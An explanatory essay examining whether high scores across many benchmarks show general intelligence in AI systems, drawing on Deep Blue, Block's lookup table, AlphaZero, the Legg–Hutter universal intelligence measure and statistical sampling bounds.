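# Whether performance across many benchmarks measures general intelligence in AI systems

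## The argument from many tasks to general intelligence

AI developers usually report results from many kinds of test, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks, law exams and questions about pictures. When one system scores well on nearly all of them, many people conclude that it is generally intelligent. Some say that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) explains as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Whether the scores support that conclusion matters to a hospital or software firm that adopts a system because of its test results, since it wants the system to cope with work that none of the tests contained.

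AI researchers have equated general intelligence with solving a wide range of problems almost since the field began. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, quotes a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that machines would soon handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Newell and his collaborators then built the General Problem Solver. It failed, but Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that it helped establish general intelligence as a goal.

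### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Raji and colleagues add that a set of tasks becomes a benchmark only once a community of researchers has adopted it as a shared standard. A suite is a collection of benchmarks or tasks whose results are reported together.

Skill is competence at one kind of task, however the system acquired it. Breadth is the number and variety of tasks a system performs well.

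Good performance can come from transfer or from coverage. Transfer is better performance on a task because of what one learned on different tasks. Coverage is good performance on a task because training, or the system's designers, had prepared for that task or something very like it. If two tourists in Rome each order dinner in passable Italian, one may have worked it out from fluent Spanish, which is transfer, while the other may have memorised the restaurant page of a phrasebook, which is coverage. A waiter could not tell them apart by hearing more orders from the same menu, but could by asking about last night's football. Good performance across many tasks is compatible with either explanation, because training and design can prepare a system for a great many tasks.

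### The steps

People usually state the argument in a sentence or two. Written out, it runs:

1. The tasks in the suite are unrelated to one another.
2. The system does well on all of them.
3. A collection of separate narrow skills is an unlikely explanation for that.
4. So the system has a general ability, which it brings to all the tasks.
5. So the system will also do well on tasks that nobody has tried it on yet.

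The general ability in step 4 does not follow from the first three steps as a matter of logic. It is an inference to the best explanation, and the rules of probability show what the inference depends on. Let G be the hypothesis that the system has a general ability, N the hypothesis that it has only a collection of narrow skills, and S the scores. Then

P(G | S) / P(N | S) = [P(S | G) / P(S | N)] × [P(G) / P(N)]

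The left side gives the odds of G against N after seeing the scores, the last bracket gives the odds beforehand, and the middle bracket is the factor by which the scores change them. If a general ability would be ten times as likely as a collection of narrow skills to produce the scores, even odds become ten to one. But if training prepared the system for nearly every task in the suite, narrow skills would produce the same scores almost as reliably, so the factor falls towards one and the odds hardly move. Adding tasks doesn't change this as long as training prepared the system for those as well.

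Step 3 is therefore the claim that P(S | N) is small, and the reason to believe it is that the tasks are unrelated. If skill at one task doesn't help with the next, someone must have supplied each skill separately, which seems like an implausible amount of work.

It is implausible that a human test-taker would succeed without general intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, uses chess to explain why. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general capacity to learn it, and could have used the same capacity to learn other things. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this inference fails for a machine that does not arrive at competence the way people do. Even among people, preparation distorts scores a little. Roitblat cites a College Board figure of 115 extra points on the SAT, the American college admissions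 test, after 20 hours of practice, and notes that language models have access to far more practice material than anyone could memorise in that time. Everyone rightly assumes a low value of P(S | N) for a law student, but assuming the same for a language model requires separate evidence.

### Three meanings of "general"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "general", which changes its meaning on the way from the scores to the prediction.

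In one sense, a general system is one with many abilities. Morris and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. They rate performance separately, using percentiles of skilled adults, so a "Competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They classify the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow system with a high level of performance. The ChatGPT of 2023 counts as general, but at "Emerging", the lowest level of AI on their scale.

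Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, formalize this sense. Let f_M(t) be the performance of model M on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Q be a probability distribution over all the tasks of interest. The generality of M is then its expected performance, E[f_M(t)], for a task t drawn at random from Q. They deliberately specify no fixed list of tasks, so a score on a particular suite is at best an estimate of generality. They also deliberately leave out any hidden trait called intelligence that produces the performance, so someone who adopts this definition can accept that a system does well across many tasks without inferring a general ability behind it.

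Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reminds AI researchers that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor, summarises this pattern. Correlation and breadth can each occur without the other. If three systems score 10, 20 and 30 percent respectively on every test in a suite, the tests correlate perfectly even though all three systems are bad at everything. If every system scores exactly 95 percent on every test, they all have breadth, but no correlation can be computed because their scores don't differ. Correlation is calculated across a population of test-takers, so it cannot be a property of one model in the way that breadth can.

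The remaining sense concerns the ability to acquire new abilities. Morris and colleagues review a definition by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, for whom AGI is AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Chollet also uses this sense when he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. A newborn child has a remarkable capacity to gain abilities despite having hardly any, while a giant table of stored answers could have many abilities and little capacity to gain more.

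Step 2 provides evidence of many abilities, but the prediction in step 5 about untried tasks needs either something closer to the capacity to acquire abilities or a guarantee that the new tasks resemble the old. Correlated scores are often used to connect the two steps, because they suggest that the many abilities share a single underlying cause. Morris and colleagues address the gap in their definition, where the general column requires "metacognitive" abilities such as learning new skills, alongside everything else. That seems sensible, but a suite of only familiar tasks doesn't test whether a system meets this requirement.

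### The published claims

The best-known early claim came from Microsoft, where Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023, the month OpenAI announced GPT-4. The paper was based on months of access to a pre-release version of the model. Bubeck and his colleagues did not rest their case on benchmarks, for two reasons he gave in an interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). First, nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data, and there were signs of contamination, meaning that test items or close copies had got into it. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench suite so that people could recognise the data, and GPT-4 had learned the code. Second, the existing tests were too easy. Bubeck was also wary of human exams. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website offering mock Amazon programming interviews,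 but employers who use such interviews take for granted that the candidate will still remember today's work tomorrow.

So the researchers looked for requests that nobody was likely to have made before. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers, reasoning that no one would have put such a drawing online. The team then deleted the lines that drew the horn, and GPT-4 restored it when asked, according to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times. They also had GPT-4 write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes and explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

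The horn example is good evidence, because the model could not have identified the missing part of an altered drawing just from having memorised the original. But the tasks were not a representative sample. The researchers picked them, judged the answers themselves and admitted that their approach was subjective and informal, which Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University complained about in the same report. Outsiders could not repeat the work on the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had used. Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level problems and then make mistakes when adding two numbers. He also said that it had not discovered new mathematics, and wondered about a later model proving the Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof, though, would be evidence of depth in one subject more than of range.

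Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a bolder claim. They wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the current models were already AGI, just as the ENIAC of 1945 was already a general-purpose computer, though slow and unreliable. They list five kinds of generality: the models handle any topic people have written about online, many sorts of task, several media, dozens of languages, and new instructions.

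The argument rests mainly on the last item. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that training one system on many tasks still produces narrow intelligence, because the system stays within what its engineers envisioned. They place the threshold for general intelligence at in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples or just a description in the prompt. One task they invented is to find "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. They also report that models can translate between languages for which the training data contained no paired examples, which is among the most direct cases of transfer in the essay.

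The paper's argument is more careful than its title suggests. The paper is sceptical of exam results and concedes that developers often tune models narrowly to the types of question on a test. Its weak point is the appeal to tasks "the designers never envisioned". When a training set is drawn from much of the internet, a task can surprise the designers and still be well represented in the text. This may be true of another of the paper's examples, a poem about cats in the style of Hemingway. Morris and colleagues objected on different grounds. They argued that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, has range but does not yet perform well enough.

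By early 2026 the models were much stronger, and the claim appeared in *Nature*, in a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego. As Erika Johnson of the same university summarises their case, general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth within them. It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, which no person achieves, or superhuman ability. Nor does it require a human-like design, because the human brain is only one form of cognitive architecture.

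They then sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, and a separate San Diego group had found in 2025 that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Frontier models had passed the first two tiers, so the authors conclude that current language models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do.

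The strength of this version is its comparison with people. We credit colleagues with general intelligence without examining their brains, so anyone who refuses the same credit to a machine should give a reason. The probability formula supplies one possible reason, which is that identical scores are weaker evidence when the test-taker could more easily have got them from narrow preparation. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, grants that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such systems, which makes it hard to rule out narrow preparation. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes some details of the comment's argument but finds a larger problem in the question itself, and objects that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

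### Where the objections fall

The main objections to the argument are compatible with one another, and they attack different steps.

- Step 1, that the tasks are unrelated, assumes that somebody chose them with care, whereas Raji and colleagues find that "general" suites are samples of convenience, assembled from what their makers had to hand.
- On step 2, that the system does well on everything, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, found a jagged profile when they tested models on ten areas of human cognition, with GPT-5 at 57 percent overall and at zero for storing long-term memories.
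- Chollet attacks step 3, the dismissal of narrow skills, on the ground that developers can buy skill with training data or built-in knowledge, for many known tasks as well as for one.
- Roitblat rejects the move from success to a general ability in step 4 as the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a test-specific method and a general one can produce the same passing score.
- Krakauer raises a rival to that same general ability, namely that models may do well or badly on many benchmarks together because they share training text and because newer models beat older ones.
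- Against step 5, the prediction about untried tasks, Dhar and colleagues report that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles intended to measure intelligence, are not consistently the ones that users prefer or that do best at practical language tasks.

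## Deep Blue and the objection from purpose-built skill

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer that IBM had built to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Many people had believed that playing chess at that level required a general ability to think, and Deep Blue's win showed that it did not. The match tested only one task, so it does not directly show whether scores across many tasks measure general intelligence.

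### Why chess seemed to test thought

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow their concept of thinking. He conceded that the problem had no practical importance, but the Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves* recounts his hope that solving it would help with other problems.

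In the 1958 paper that contains the remark about machines matching the range of the human mind, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020). Simon helped write a program meant to imitate how a grandmaster thinks, and he assumed that a champion machine would win in roughly that way.

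Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that a program that could only play chess would never be able to beat every player. Programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but they would be generally intelligent, as moody as people, and might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." *Retrospective Review of Gödel, Escher, Bach*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quotes the passage. Hofstadter was applying the argument from many tasks to a single task. In the notation of the probability formula, he took P(S | N), the chance that a narrow system would get the result, to be about zero.

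John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, was more careful. He liked the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod's description of chess as the fruit fly of AI. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are convenient, without assuming that flies have every trait an animal can have. Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes McCarthy's explanation that chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others".

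### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program works on a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each legal reply branches again. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, puts the typical number of legal moves at about 35. The program cannot follow most branches to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth, gives each position there a score, and works back towards the root. At its own turns it takes the branch with the highest score. At the opponent's turns it takes the lowest, on the assumption that the opponent will choose whatever hurts most. If s′ stands for the positions one move after s, the value of s is

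V(s) = max V(s′) when the program is to move, and V(s) = min V(s′) when the opponent is.

This is the minimax rule, but the full tree is too large to search. Six moves by each side lead to 35¹² final positions, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed more than 500 years to examine them all.

Alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees it a small advantage, and it now considers move B. The first reply it examines wins the program's queen for nothing. The program can reject B without examining the opponent's other replies, because they could only make B worse, and B is already worse than A. If the program always examined the strongest moves first, it would need to search only about 3.7 billion of those 3.4 × 10¹⁸ positions, which would take 18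 seconds. No program orders its moves that well, so the real saving is smaller. Deep Blue typically looked six to eight moves ahead, and twenty or more along some lines that its designers had programmed it to pursue further.

The scores at the end of each line came from an evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the usual form, which is a weighted sum:

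v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ measures a feature of the position, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure or king safety, and its weight w reflects how much that feature matters. Deep Blue's function had about 8,000 parts, many of them for special kinds of position. IBM's engineers set its values using thousands of master games, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped to tune it. The engineers built the function into 480 custom chips, which also generated the moves and controlled part of the search.

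Deep Blue hardly needed to search in some phases of the game. It had an opening book of more than 4,000 positions, a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, and tables covering every ending with five or fewer pieces.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), the three IBM engineers who wrote the fullest technical account, credit five things for the win: a search engine on a single chip, massive parallelism, search extensions, a complex evaluation function, and good use of the grandmaster games. Everything on that list except the parallelism is specific to playing games, and most of it is specific to chess. After Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996, the team doubled the machine's size and speed. Murray Campbell told AI Business in *25 Years Ago Today* that they also put much more knowledge of good and bad positions into the hardware. Deep Blue's skill is therefore a very clear case of coverage, since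 its designers prepared it for only one task.

### The reactions

Several of the best-known reactions date from February 1996, when Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov but lost the match. They appear in a New York Times article that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck in Shallows*.

Simon was willing to say that Deep Blue thought. He held that thinking consists of recognising things and searching selectively, and Deep Blue discarded useless lines much as a human player does, though it used more brute force than he had expected. The 1997 win came thirty years later than he had forecast, but in the email exchange Rapaport and Simon (1998) he called his 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again.

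The philosopher John Searle replied that chess is mathematically trivial because both players see the whole board and every position has a best move. He concluded that a machine that beats us at chess is no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than we do. This is a good comparison, and it contains most of the purpose-built objection. Searle also held that a machine must be conscious to have human intelligence. That requirement would count just as much against a machine that could do everything, so it doesn't help decide whether doing many things is evidence of a general ability.

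"My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the newspaper. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as it can fly without flapping its wings.

Davis, who also wrote after the 1996 match, came closer to proposing a test by pointing to questions Deep Blue could not answer. It could produce extraordinary moves, but it could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. Any child who has learned the game can answer both, though chess tournaments don't test for either. Deep Blue's skill did not carry over even to other questions about chess. Davis thought Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game to work out where the machine was weak. Deep Blue lacked this ability, although Kasparov's defeat the following year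 shows that it doesn't guarantee a win.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told his students after the 1996 match that computers were many years from challenging the best players. In *How Intelligent Is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted the mistake but still called the machine unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won. He said the essence of intelligence was "breadth, or the ability to react creatively to a wide variety of situations". Breadth and creativity are different things, and an argument from performance on many tasks has to show that the first is evidence of the second.

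But McDermott rejected the complaint that Deep Blue merely searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must build it from steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a brain's neurons are as blind as a chip. Grandmasters also can't tell by introspection what their brains are doing. If most of their skill came from comparing the board with 10,000 positions they had studied, we would call it insight because the right position "just occurs to them", but a computer that openly checked all 10,000 would look as plodding as Deep Blue. McDermott called the machine a "little bit" intelligent. He too used an analogy with flight, saying that denying that it thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap.

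McDermott's reply separates two easily confused complaints about Deep Blue. One is that its method was mechanical, which will be true of any machine and probably of brains. The other is that the method worked only for chess. A grandmaster's 10,000 remembered positions are also useless outside chess, but Chollet is still right that human players need a general capacity to learn them.

The remaining objection is that a task people solve with a general ability may also be solved by a special method, so how much thought a task demands of a person is a poor guide to how much it demands of a machine. Van Gelder suggests a limit to this objection, because chess is a formal system in which the rules fix every option and nothing outside the board matters, while conversation and shopping have no such boundaries. Special methods may work only in closed systems, in which case success at open-ended tasks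 would be better evidence than success at chess. This is reasonable, but van Gelder also guessed that machines might need centuries to acquire common sense, and within three decades judges were mistaking GPT-4.5 for a human.

### A thousand programs behind one switch

The natural response to Deep Blue is to test machines on more tasks. Descartes proposed such a test in the seventeenth century. As van Gelder retells it, a machine may do some things better than any person, but only the things its makers designed it to do, whereas people can do a great many things tolerably well because reason is a "universal instrument". Deep Blue fails this test because it cannot even play checkers.

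The test works only if nobody can fit enough special devices into one machine. A thousand programs, each as specialised as Deep Blue, could be bundled with a switch that starts the right one for each task. On a suite drawn from those thousand tasks, the bundle would score close to 100 percent. It would also count as quite general by the definitions of Morris and Dhar and their colleagues, which concern range and level of performance. But improving the chess program would not improve the program that reads X-rays, and adding a thousand-and-first task would take as much work as adding the first. If examiners drew 50 tasks at random from 10,000 kinds, of which the bundle handled a thousand, it would pass about five.

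The way AI research has often advanced could produce such a bundle. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, observed that the field proceeds largely "by tackling one task after another", from game-playing to medical diagnosis. He treated the functions that an intelligent system needs, such as acquiring knowledge, as an almost independent dimension. A table of benchmark scores leaves out that dimension, as would a history that listed only the tasks.

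The switch is the part of the thought experiment most open to attack. It can be trivial if every task arrives with a label, but if people can type anything, it has to work out that a message about a landlord and a missing deposit calls for some law, some arithmetic and a polite letter, and then combine the results. A switch that could do this for almost any request would contain something general. Even if the brain is also a bundle of specialised parts, it differs from the thousand programs because what a person learns in one activity is often useful in another, while the programs share nothing.

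### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described the limiting case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. The number of sequences of sentences that a person could type in an hour is vast but finite. Programmers pick out all those that read as conversations in which one party responds sensibly, perhaps by imagining what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say, and store them in the machine. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The machine could talk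 sensibly for an hour about anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence it displays is that of its programmers.

Block also gives a chess example. Jones holds his own against two grandmasters at once, until someone notices that he is copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are still good, but they aren't evidence of Jones's own ability.

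An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the argument concerns what intelligence is, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. Newell and Simon had suggested that intelligence consists in avoiding such combinatorial explosions. Block says that adding this to the definition concedes that the inner workings matter. *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

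Block's answer works against a definition of intelligence, but the argument from many tasks is an inference to the best explanation, so the size of the table matters a great deal. If a system has talked sensibly for an hour about subjects of the judge's choosing, we can dismiss the idea that it is reading from 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations. But a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks. If it has 10,000 questions, a table with 10,000 rows gets full marks and would fit on any phone. Deep Blue's endgame tables were a working example. Block also describes a more practical hybrid, with a smaller store of conversations and a bag of tricks for everything else, and something like it is a more realistic worry than the full table.

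### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is harder to classify than either Deep Blue or Block's machine. Silver and colleagues designed it in answer to chess programs so closely tuned to their game that only significant human effort could adapt them to another problem. AlphaZero starts with the rules and no other knowledge of the game. A neural network takes a position s and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v:

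(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The adjustable numbers θ are random at first, so the network's advice is worthless. The program then plays against itself, using the network to steer its search. The search produces a set of move probabilities, π, and each game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the numbers in θ from growing too large. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

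DeepMind used this procedure for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with the same network design and almost identical settings. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the champion shogi program after less than two. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

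But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random numbers every time. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a chess network cannot play Go well. The learning procedure is general, but it produces specialists, and a system that switched between the three networks would be a small bundle of them.

Block allowed that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning could have intelligence of its own rather than just echo its makers. By that standard, AlphaZero's skill at chess is its own in a way that Deep Blue's was not, because no grandmaster supplied any of it. But learning the skill this way doesn't make it any more general. AlphaZero also trained on about 2.9 billion positions for each game it learned (700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each), which is hard to reconcile with Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. And all three games have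 exact rules, two players and no hidden information.

AlphaZero also makes it more credible that a system's breadth comes from a bundle of narrow skills. One argument against that explanation was that people would have to work hard to supply each skill. IBM's experts spent years on chess, but DeepMind's procedure reached a superhuman level in each of three games within a day. When a single procedure can produce specialists that quickly, the labour involved is a weaker reason to rule out a bundle. Developers of language models can do something comparable by buying training data one domain at a time.

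### Moving the goalposts

People who build AI systems have long complained about such objections. Whenever a machine does something that used to count as a sign of intelligence, they say, critics decide that it never was one. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, known as the AI effect, as a recurring feature of the field. Hofstadter himself had included a version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which he called Tesler's theorem: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Shannon had predicted in 1950 that skilled chess machines would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow their concept of thinking, and most commentators on Deep Blue narrowed the concept. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in the 1996 article what the next "arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or a tax return that survives an audit.

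The complaint is sometimes fair, but changing a test after learning how a machine passed it can be an ordinary response to evidence. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a narrow system had little chance of beating Kasparov. IBM then built one that beat him and published an account of how it worked. P(S | N) for chess turned out to be much higher than people had thought, so a win at chess by any machine was weaker evidence of general ability than they had believed. Those on Simon's side of the argument have to accept that revision too.

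A new test is legitimate if its proponents can identify the special method that beat the old one, or related tasks on which the winning system fails, and if they would hold a person to the same standard. Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate pass easily. McDermott's demand for breadth also passes, and it was not invented to deny Deep Blue credit, since Descartes had asked for a range of skills more than three centuries earlier. Critics who assume after every success that there must be some trick, without identifying one, are evading the evidence and should at least say what result would change their minds.

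A replacement test can also be proposed in good faith and still be open to purpose-built skill. One contribution to AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* workshop (1997) was titled "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", and the AI specialist Omar Syed later designed Arimaa, a board game meant to be simple for people and very hard for computers. By 2015, programs could beat strong Arimaa players. A harder board game is still one closed task that a team can prepare for. Hernández-Orallo (2020) describes the same cycle in AI benchmarks, where systems quickly reach "superhuman" scores, often through shortcuts in the data, and researchers respond with a more complex benchmark. The same question applies to each new version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, whether the change blocks a special-purpose method or only makes the puzzles harder.

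Hofstadter's change of position in 1996 was partly legitimate, because he had learned something about chess and said so. He then chose music and literature as the new test, saying that they require a soul and that it would be terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level. He had at least named his next test, but he gave no reason to think that special-purpose methods would work less well for composing than they had for chess.

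## Choosing the tasks: what a sample can support

Anyone who tests a machine on more than chess has to choose the other tasks. No suite contains every task its users care about, so they treat it as a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Polling firms do the same when they interview a thousand voters, but they can say which population those voters come from. The population that a suite of AI tasks represents is often unclear, and until someone specifies it, the scores are weak evidence about untested tasks.

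### Every task a computer could set

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most ambitious answer. It defines intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and includes in that range every environment a computer program could describe.

In their scheme, an agent sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, so the scheme can represent almost any task. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

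The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
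- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's overall score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite.

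Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. On an IQ test, 10 is the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that likewise rewards agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns. A complex environment gets a low weight even if it is easy, for example because it pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

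Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. It excels only at chess, an environment too complex to be given much weight, and can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher, because it can learn a little in a great many environments.

Nobody can run the full test, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting. There is some reason to be wary of that appeal, since Occam's razor is advice about what to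 believe when several explanations fit the evidence, and it doesn't follow that the tasks people need done are mostly simple. A hospital, for example, would not want to give more weight to the patients' cases that shorter programs could describe.

### The reference machine

A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so K(μ) depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter treated this as minor because any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program. Switching machines therefore lengthens a description by at most the length of that program, which they expected to be small for reasonable machines.

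Eight years later, Hutter helped show that the choice of reference machine matters a great deal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score when it and the test use the same reference machine. They find AIXI's first action and construct an environment that forever gives no reward to an agent that starts with that action and full reward to an agent that starts with any other. Then they choose a reference machine for the test that gives this environment, say, 99.9 percent of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

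All the other environments keep a thousandth of their old weight, about what they would have if each of their programs were ten bits longer. Such a small difference in program length can therefore reverse the ranking. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine places it arbitrarily close to the top.

Their proofs also contain a version of Block's lookup table. If rewards in the distant future count for little, an agent can score almost as well as AIXI by storing what AIXI would do for a limited number of initial steps and looking it up. So even a population containing every computable task does not rule out stored answers, although the table would be absurdly large.

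Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural machine, so it is hard to defend the measure by saying that no honest examiner would choose a contrived one. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, which found that the calculation has no stable answer. An examiner could require a machine with a short translator to some standard machine, but someone would then have to choose the standard. The defence may still be good enough for broad comparisons, such as Deep Blue against a simple learner. It doesn't make Υ an objective scale, and Leike and Hutter call the scores "entirely subjective".

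### What a random sample guarantees

Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's average score over a distribution Q of tasks. Their defence of testing on many tasks doesn't require a universal population of tasks. If someone draws tasks from Q independently and at random, the average score on those tasks approaches the average over all of Q as the sample grows.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the speed. For scores between 0 and 1,

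P(|x − G| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

where n is the number of sampled tasks, x is the average score on them, G is the true average over Q, and ε is the margin of error. For 95 percent confidence the right-hand side should equal 0.05, which gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 50 tasks the margin is about ±0.19, and with 500 it is about ±0.06. A system that averages 0.80 on 50 random tasks therefore has a true average between 0.61 and 0.99, while the same result on 500 tasks would put it between 0.74 and 0.86. A margin of ±0.01 would take more than 18,000 tasks. Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it allows for scores that vary as much as possible. If a system's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2 from task to task, the usual approximation gives about ±0.06 with 50 tasks.

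Unlike the inference to a general ability, this argument works however the system got its skills. An examiner who tested the bundle of a thousand specialised programs on a random sample of the 10,000 kinds of task would correctly conclude, without looking inside the bundle, that it can do roughly a tenth of them. Random sampling therefore lets us go from step 2 of the original argument (good scores) to a version of step 5 (good performance on untried tasks) without assuming the general ability in step 4.

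The conclusion is only about an average, though. A true average of 0.80 could mean that the system scores 0.80 on every task, or that it scores 1.00 on four-fifths of the tasks and 0 on the rest. The difference matters to someone with one particular new task in mind, and the average doesn't show which is the case.

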